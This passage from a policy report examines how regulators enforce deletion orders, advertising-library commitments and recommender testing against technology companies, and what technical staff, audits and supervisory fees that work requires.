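Retraining can undo much of what a deletion order achieves. A company may lawfully train a new model on data it is allowed to use, with the same engineers and the methods it developed on the old data. It may also use the old model to label new pictures and train the replacement on those labels, which passes on much of what the old model learned. An order therefore has to cover models developed with the help of the deleted one. In an Illinois settlement, Clearview agreed to delete its old face templates, but the settlement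 allowed it to compute them again under an exemption in the law and recorded that the plaintiffs knew it would do so or already had.

Retraining a large language model without one person's data could cost millions, so developers look for ways to make the existing model forget it. The authority then has to check whether the information is gone or only harder to reach. In 2024 Shengyuan Hu and colleagues took models that had supposedly forgotten certain material and trained them a little more on a small amount of loosely related text. The models began to produce the material again. An official should therefore also test such a model after some further training, since the developer will probably train it again.

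### When the company offers the terms

Under Article 71 of the Digital Services Act, a company can offer commitments during a case, and the Commission can make them binding. TikTok offered commitments on its advertising library, the public archive in which very large platforms must show who advertised what to whom. In May 2025 the Commission had provisionally found that the library was hard to search and left out necessary information about the content of advertisements, the users they targeted and who had paid for them.

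TikTok's commitments became binding on 5 December 2025. It has to add each advertisement to its library within 24 hours, shown in full as it appeared in the feed and with its web links. It also has to publish the targeting criteria the advertiser chose and aggregate data on the sex, age group and country of the users reached. It must improve the library's search functions too. The deadlines range from two to twelve months, so the last one falls in December 2026.

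On the same day, the Commission fined X, partly for failings in its own advertising archive. TikTok paid nothing. In return, the Commission got specific terms from the company that knew best what its systems could record, and it avoided an appeal. TikTok would struggle to argue later that it could not meet a 24-hour deadline it had offered. If it breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can fine it without first proving a breach of the underlying rule.

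A drawback of a decision on commitments is that it does not establish that the company broke the law, a finding that a rival or a consumer suing for damages might have used. A company will also tend to offer commitments that cost it little. An advertising library does not affect how long people watch, but the changes the Commission wants to TikTok's feed probably would, so TikTok has less reason to offer them.

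An official can easily check the library's terms by buying 300 small advertisements through ordinary accounts and recording the content, targeting, payer and time of first appearance of each. A day after each one appears, a program looks it up in the library and compares every field with the official's record. If all 300 are there and correct, the true failure rate for advertisements like these is probably below 1 per cent. The test would not cover advertisements that TikTok handles differently, such as those from its largest customers, so the official should also collect some advertisements from the feeds of test accounts.

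### Repeating the test

Passing a test shows only that the software complied on that day. An update a week later may accidentally break a safeguard, for example if engineers replace the program that selects candidate videos and the rule for varying the feed no longer recognises some videos. If failures can start at any time, an annual test leaves them undiscovered for six months on average, and a quarterly test for six weeks. The Digital Services Act already requires a yearly independent audit of very large platforms, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor.

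Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly reports a failure 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve monthly tests is 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). If the authority repeats every failed test on new accounts and acts only when the repeat also fails, the chance of acting on a false alarm that year falls to about 3 per cent, assuming the errors are independent.

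For a recommender system, a schedule might look like this:

| Part of the schedule | What it could require |
|---|---|
| Regular dates | A test every quarter, so that results are comparable over time |
| Unannounced dates | At least two more a year, in case the company prepares for the regular ones |
| Updates | Notice from the company before it changes the ranking formula or a safeguard, and a new test within 30 days |
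| Fixed part | The same script, sample size and pass mark each time |
| Changing part | New accounts and some new subjects, so that the company cannot adjust only what it knows the authority will test |
| Records | The version tested, with a working copy that the company keeps for a year |
| After a failure | A second test within a week, then a written explanation and a deadline for repair |
| Costs | Who pays for the tests and any outside reviewer |
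| End | When the company has passed an agreed number of tests, not on a fixed date |

A large platform updates its software many times a day, so the company and the authority may argue over which updates count as changes to the ranking. The order can avoid this by requiring the company to run a short automatic test on every new version and give the authority access to the results. The authority then needs its full test mainly to check that the company runs and reports the automatic one honestly.

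The pass mark also needs a review date. A target that is demanding in the first year may be easy in the third, and a change in the product may make it irrelevant. For instance, if Meta began showing housing advertisements in chatbot conversations, a target based on feed views would not cover those advertisements.

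## Staffing: the technical skills an authority needs

An authority that orders quarterly tests of a feed needs staff who can run them. It needs other technical skills much earlier in the case, and most authorities have too few people with any of these skills.

### The skills each stage needs

An authority needs a data engineer to write its requests for information, because a data engineer knows how companies store records and can load and check them. Suppose an official wants to measure how much teenagers in Paris use an app after midnight. Servers usually record times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is two hours behind Paris in summer. An official who doesn't know this would count from midnight in the records, which is 2 a.m. in Paris, and miss the two hours when much of the late-night use probably happens.

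Testing requires a statistician. Suppose officials check 40 subjects, from dieting to gambling, to see whether a feed narrows, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. Even if the feed never narrows, they should expect two false positives on average. If nobody on the team points this out, they may build a case on those results.

To write the technical characterisation, the authority needs somebody who has trained models. The Department of War's memo on Anthropic said that a deployed model could degrade as new data came in, so either no such person checked the memo or the department ignored their advice.

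An authority needs an interface researcher to test whether a company's controls work for ordinary people, by watching people try to use them. An official who already knows that a "not interested" button exists will find it in seconds and may conclude that everybody can. If a problem stops 30 per cent of users, a researcher who watches five users has an 83 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). Measuring how common the problem is, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points, takes about 100 users.

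Authorities also need security staff, because they hold companies' secrets and personal data. In 2023 the CFPB disclosed that an employee had sent confidential records on about 256,000 consumers to a personal email account. A company that wants to refuse a regulator access can cite such an incident for years.

Finally, an authority needs someone to translate between its engineers and its lawyers, from the first request to the last appeal. The British Commissioner's lawyers never mentioned Clearview's UK trial to the First-tier Tribunal, although the penalty notice relied on it. Someone who had followed the evidence from the investigation to the hearing would probably have noticed the omission.

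### The European Commission's teams

About 138 full-time-equivalent staff supervised very large platforms under the Digital Services Act in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They cost €21.2 million, and contracts, computer systems and other expenses another €21.4 million. That year the Commission sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal proceedings, issued seven sets of provisional findings and fined X. It had opened 19 proceedings since 2023, or about one for every seven staff. The same staff also had to maintain databases, support the board of national regulators and watch platforms with no open case.

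Two thirds of the 138 staff were contract agents, who usually have to leave after at most six years, well before the end of a case as long as Google Shopping, which took nearly 14 years.

The budget pays for less outside expertise than its headings suggest. Of the €3.55 million the Commission spent on "external experts", €3.41 million went to IT contractors who build and maintain its databases and communication tools. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a group of scientists in the Commission's own research service, received €1 million for technical support in investigations. That is a fifth of what the EU's intellectual property office received from the same fund for advice on infringements such as counterfeit goods. The centre's total cost is probably higher, because the research service has its own budget.

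The Commission plans to have 270 full-time staff on this work in 2027, at an average cost of about €150,000 each, according to its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026). The workload is growing. Peers records that the Commission supervised 25 services in June 2026 and added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August.

The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*). Not all of these staff work on regulation, because some of the Office's six units promote AI or fund research. The compliance and safety units do most of the work on general-purpose models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Office's code of practice for developers recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for implementing the AI Act.

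The Office also needs computing power, and the Act does not explain where it should come from. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published evidence that AI agents succeed at more hacking tasks when testers give them a larger computing budget. A tester with little computing power will therefore tend to underestimate how dangerous a model is.

### Teams in France, Britain and the United States

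France set up the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN) in 2020. Its staff of about 20, mostly data scientists, work for whichever French regulator or ministry needs them. In 2022 it helped the data protection authority and a cryptographer build a demonstration of an age check. The website learns that a visitor is old enough but not who they are, and the service that confirms the visitor's age does not learn which website they are visiting. An authority can point to a working demonstration when a company says such a check is impossible.

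The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has had a data unit since 2019, with several dozen data scientists, engineers and behavioural researchers. For a study of digital advertising, the unit analysed a week of British search queries from Google and Bing to find out whether Google's larger volume of rare queries gave it an advantage that rivals could not match. Answering this without relying on either company's summary requires staff who can handle billions of records.

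Ofcom has a much larger budget, about £92 million for online safety in 2025–26, but most of its staff in this area are not engineers. It pays outside organisations to do some of its testing. For an Ofcom study published in 2024, an American research institute examined about 37,000 search results on self-harm and suicide and found that about one in five led in a single click to content that glorified or encouraged self-harm or suicide.

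The AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no enforcement powers, so it tests models only with the developers' agreement. It has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of about £66 million a year and priority access to national supercomputers. Ofcom can compel companies but has far fewer people who could examine a language model.

In the United States, the FTC opened an Office of Technology in 2023. In 2024, its staff explained why hashing a telephone number does not make it anonymous. Hashing turns the number into a string of characters that nobody can simply convert back. But there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that hashes a billion a second can try them all in ten seconds and see which one matches. A regulator can use this explanation to answer a company that says it holds only hashes, not telephone numbers.

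The agencies have since shrunk. The FTC had about 1,315 staff in early 2025, and in May its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress he planned to cut that to about 1,100. The CFPB's chief technologist, Erie Meyer, resigned in February 2025 as the new administration stopped most of the Bureau's work. In April the Bureau's leadership tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 staff. A judge blocked the dismissals, and the litigation continued into 2026. In July 2025 Congress cut the ceiling on the Bureau's funding by nearly half. The Bureau had earlier published its code for estimating borrowers' race, but it would find it hard to produce anything similar now.

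### Four ways to get the skills

An authority can hire permanent staff, borrow specialists from a team that serves several authorities, pay outside experts, or require the company to pay for an audit.

| | Cost to the authority | Speed | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | About €135,000 to €250,000 a year each at the Commission | Slow to hire, quick afterwards | Good, if rules cover their next job | Best |
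| Shared government team | Split between authorities | Depends on who else is waiting | Good, but a ministry may set its priorities | Good, if the law lets authorities share files |
| Outside experts | Nine Commission contracts in 2025 averaged about €390,000 | Months to agree a contract | Depends on their other clients | More people hold the evidence |
| Audit paid for by the company | Almost nothing | Once a year | Company chooses and pays the auditor | Company knows what the auditor tests |

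Outside experts suit work that an authority needs once, such as a psychiatrist's opinion on videos about dieting. But a good expert has usually worked for somebody with an interest in the result. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, warn about experts with undisclosed ties to the companies under investigation. Their survey of reform proposals includes an example of disclosed ties. The think tank CERRE, which proposed a European Digital Agency, has members that the agency would supervise. Experts can also be biased against a company, as X argued about the two experts it named in the French investigation. An authority should publish its experts' clients and campaigns from the last few years before the company finds them.

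A team shared between authorities makes sense for skills that one authority needs for only a few weeks a year, but it works less well when two authorities need the same person at once. Britain's privacy, competition, communications and financial regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but this does not give them more engineers. Zenner and Koomen want the EU to copy the forum first and then, in its 2028–2034 budget period, turn an existing agency into one that investigates platforms and AI developers. They chose an existing agency because governments resist paying for new ones.

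### How the mandatory audits have turned out

The Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit. Platforms choose the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. The fee cannot depend on the result. After an unfavourable report, the platform has a month to set out what it will change.

These rules make it harder to buy a favourable opinion, but auditors still have to decide what counts as compliance. The Act requires "effective" measures against risks without defining them, and the platform tells the auditor what benchmarks it uses. An auditor can confirm that a platform's rule for varying the feed worked in 99 per cent of sessions and never ask whether the rule is too lax.

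In the first round of audits, which platforms published in late 2024, some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An accounting firm understandably doesn't want to contradict the regulator a month later, but this left the Commission with the least help on the questions most in dispute. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in KPMG's magazine *Compact*, reports that the second round covered 23 services and revealed problems with transparency and user protection. KPMG sells these audits, so its magazine is a poor judge of whether they are worth the money.

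Platforms may remove confidential passages from published audit reports, and readers cannot see how much testing supports a one-line conclusion. The Commission can find out by requesting information from the auditors. Officials can therefore use an audit to learn what records exist. If an auditor tested a safeguard on 200 accounts, the platform can evidently extract the data for 200 accounts and can do so again for the Commission.

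### The fee that pays for supervision

The platforms also pay for the Commission's own staff. Each year the Commission estimates the cost of supervision for the following year and divides it among the services in proportion to their monthly users. No provider pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide annual net income.

The cap moves the cost from one company to another. Suppose supervision costs €10 million, and platforms A, B and C have 100 million, 100 million and 50 million users. If fees depended only on user numbers, they would pay €4 million, €4 million and €2 million. If A made no profit, it pays nothing, and B and C cover its share in proportion to their users. B then pays about €6.7 million and C about €3.3 million, provided their own caps allow it. For B's cap to allow this, B would need a profit of at least €13.3 billion.

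Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024. Meta and TikTok called the method flawed and the fees disproportionate, according to InnovationAus' *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*, which mistakenly gives the 0.05 per cent cap as the fee itself. Meta had complained that loss-making companies pay nothing, however much supervision they need. The complaint has some merit, since a platform's profit is a poor guide to the risks it creates, but the rule also protects small or struggling services from a bill they cannot pay.

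TikTok challenged how the European Commission estimated user numbers. According to the General Court's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the Commission set aside the companies' own figures for 2023 and used estimates from two data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, because the platforms counted users in different ways and some kept their methods confidential. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the reported figures and asked for more information if it doubted them.

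The judges mostly agreed with the Commission on this point. They said that the Commission could use a common method and outside data, and that the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. If the data firms overestimated every service by 20 per cent, the shares would stay the same, but an error that affected only some services would change them, for instance if the firms counted app users more generously than website visitors. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, conclude that the rulings did not settle whether relying on such data is fair.

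The Commission lost because it had attached the method to each company's fee decision. The judges held that the method belonged in a delegated act, a type of EU legislation on which the Commission must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. They annulled the decisions for 2023 but kept them in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

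The 12 months have not started, because the Commission appealed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the appeal in Meta's case to 20 November 2025, and MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports appeals against both companies. By the end of 2025, all the companies charged fees that year had paid them, for a total of €54.8 million. By March 2026 there were 11 cases about the fees, including ones brought by Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat.

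The outcome may affect more than the fees, because the General Court said that "users" must mean the same thing for fees as for deciding which platforms are very large. A counting method adopted for one purpose would therefore be hard to ignore for the other. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, notes that this matters most to smaller and mixed services near the threshold of 45 million users. The judges found no fault with the data scientists' right to choose a common method. The Commission made a legal mistake that more engineers would not have prevented.

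### Whether skill is the real shortage

Some critics think authorities have bigger problems than a lack of technical skill. More skill would not have helped Ofcom collect its fine from 4chan, which has no assets in Britain. The European Commission also needed little technical skill for its first fine on X, since most of the evidence was on the website.

Pay is another obstacle. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for senior technical jobs, converted into dollars:

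| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000 to $422,000 |

The comparison exaggerates the Office's disadvantage a little. EU staff pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax, and those who move to Brussels from abroad usually receive an allowance of 16 per cent. The allowance would lift the top of the Office's range to about $126,000, which is where the British institute's range starts. A large gap remains, but the British institute has hired many specialists for well below what companies pay, so an authority doesn't have to match company salaries to recruit.

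Slow hiring can be as serious a problem as low pay. The Commission expected to spend €58.2 million on supervising platforms in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, largely because new staff arrived later than planned. The money was available because the companies had already paid their fees. Gardhouse and colleagues cite reports that slow procedures, internal paperwork and pressure to balance nationalities also delayed hiring at the AI Office.

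Political will is harder to measure. Zenner and Koomen report that in early 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, ordered the delay of a fine on Google Search that competition officials had already prepared. In Britain, the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority in January 2025 with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, while pressing regulators to promote growth. Zenner and Koomen also report a 76 per cent shortfall in the staff needed to supervise companies under the Digital Markets Act. The two problems can be linked, because a government that dislikes a regulator's work can leave its vacancies unfilled.

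Black and colleagues' interviews on US fair lending show how will, law and skill interact. Regulators expect a lender whose model disadvantages a group to look for a fairer model. Most lenders described a method called drop-one, in which they remove one input, retrain the model, check whether the gap between groups has narrowed, and repeat for each input. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that were almost as accurate as the original. A former regulator said that companies generally did little more than remove or change variables, and that several accepted no loss of accuracy.

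Drop-one testing, which removes one input at a time, produces only 40 alternatives for a model with 40 inputs. An examiner who has built such models would ask why the lender stopped there, but a less experienced one may accept the report. One engineer said lenders mostly test for race and sex, although the law protects other groups, because "the regulators are fine with what we're doing". This is evidence that companies adjust their effort to what examiners can recognise or choose to ask about.

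But the interviews also support the sceptics. Lenders avoided some of the better methods, which use data on race to correct the model, because they feared a court would call that intentional discrimination. Regulators knew they could not settle this on their own. Before the CFPB changed its regulation, it had also announced that it would no longer assess bias on statistical evidence alone, which left its statisticians with little to do. Black and colleagues interviewed no state regulators or staff of small lenders, so their findings may not apply to those groups.

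In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly that officials cannot learn enough about fast-changing technology and that industry will shape any rules written for it, so lawmakers should mostly rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and injury. The risk of capture is real, because most people who understand ranking systems have worked for the companies that run them and can expect to go back. Ireland, for example, appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its data protection commissioners.

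General laws still require expertise. A judge who hears an ordinary claim for damages has to know what the software did, and a court in Vienna had to appoint an expert to explain a single credit score. An authority can reduce the risk of capture by industry by publishing its specialists' previous employers, keeping them off cases about those employers, and barring them for a year or two from joining a company they investigated. A longer bar would deter applicants whom the authority already struggles to attract.

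### The smallest team for three cases

Suppose one authority had to handle the Bunnings, TeamBank and TikTok cases within 18 months. After leave, training and meetings, each person has about 60 working weeks in that time. The figures below are rough estimates of the technical work in weeks, up to the final decision:

| Skill | Bunnings (facial recognition) | TeamBank (credit) | TikTok (ranking) | Total |
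|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineering | 8 | 10 | 30 | 48 |
| Statistics | 6 | 12 | 14 | 32 |
| Machine learning | 4 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| Interface research | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Translation between engineers and lawyers | 10 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| Total | 34 | 43 | 96 | 173 |

The Bunnings case costs the least to staff because the main task is to trace what the system does with a face at each step and check the supplier's settings. A small test for false alerts takes most of the statistician's time. In the TeamBank case, the data engineer has to match the agency's scores to the bank's decisions before the statistician can run the test at the cut-off. The machine learning specialist reruns old applications, changing only the agency's score.

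The TikTok case takes more than half of the total. The data engineer has to script the test accounts, repair the scripts whenever the app changes, and load the company's logs. Labelling the videos is additional work. If two experts each spend 30 seconds on each of 20,000 videos, they need 333 hours between them, or about nine working weeks. The authority can hire outside clinicians to do the labelling.

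No skill requires more than 60 weeks of work, so one person for each is enough. The interface researcher and the security specialist would each be busy less than a third of the time, so the authority could borrow them from a shared team. That leaves four permanent technical staff: a data engineer, a statistician, a machine learning specialist and a translator. The authority would also need lawyers and a head of investigation.

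The estimate assumes that the companies answer the requests and that the team writes simple test accounts for one app. The Commission spent two and a half years building its own tools, although it intended them for many platforms. If every task takes twice as long as estimated, the authority needs nine people: two data engineers, two statisticians, two translators and one of each of the others. At the Commission's 2027 costs, six full-time staff would cost between €1.2 million and €2.2 million over the 18 months, depending on contract type. A case about a language model would need a different team. METR, which looks almost entirely at what advanced models might do when they act on their own, employs about 30 people.

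A team of four loses a whole skill whenever somebody leaves. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one will leave within 18 months is about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶). The first extra hire should therefore be someone who can do two of the jobs, such as a statistician who can also build the data systems.
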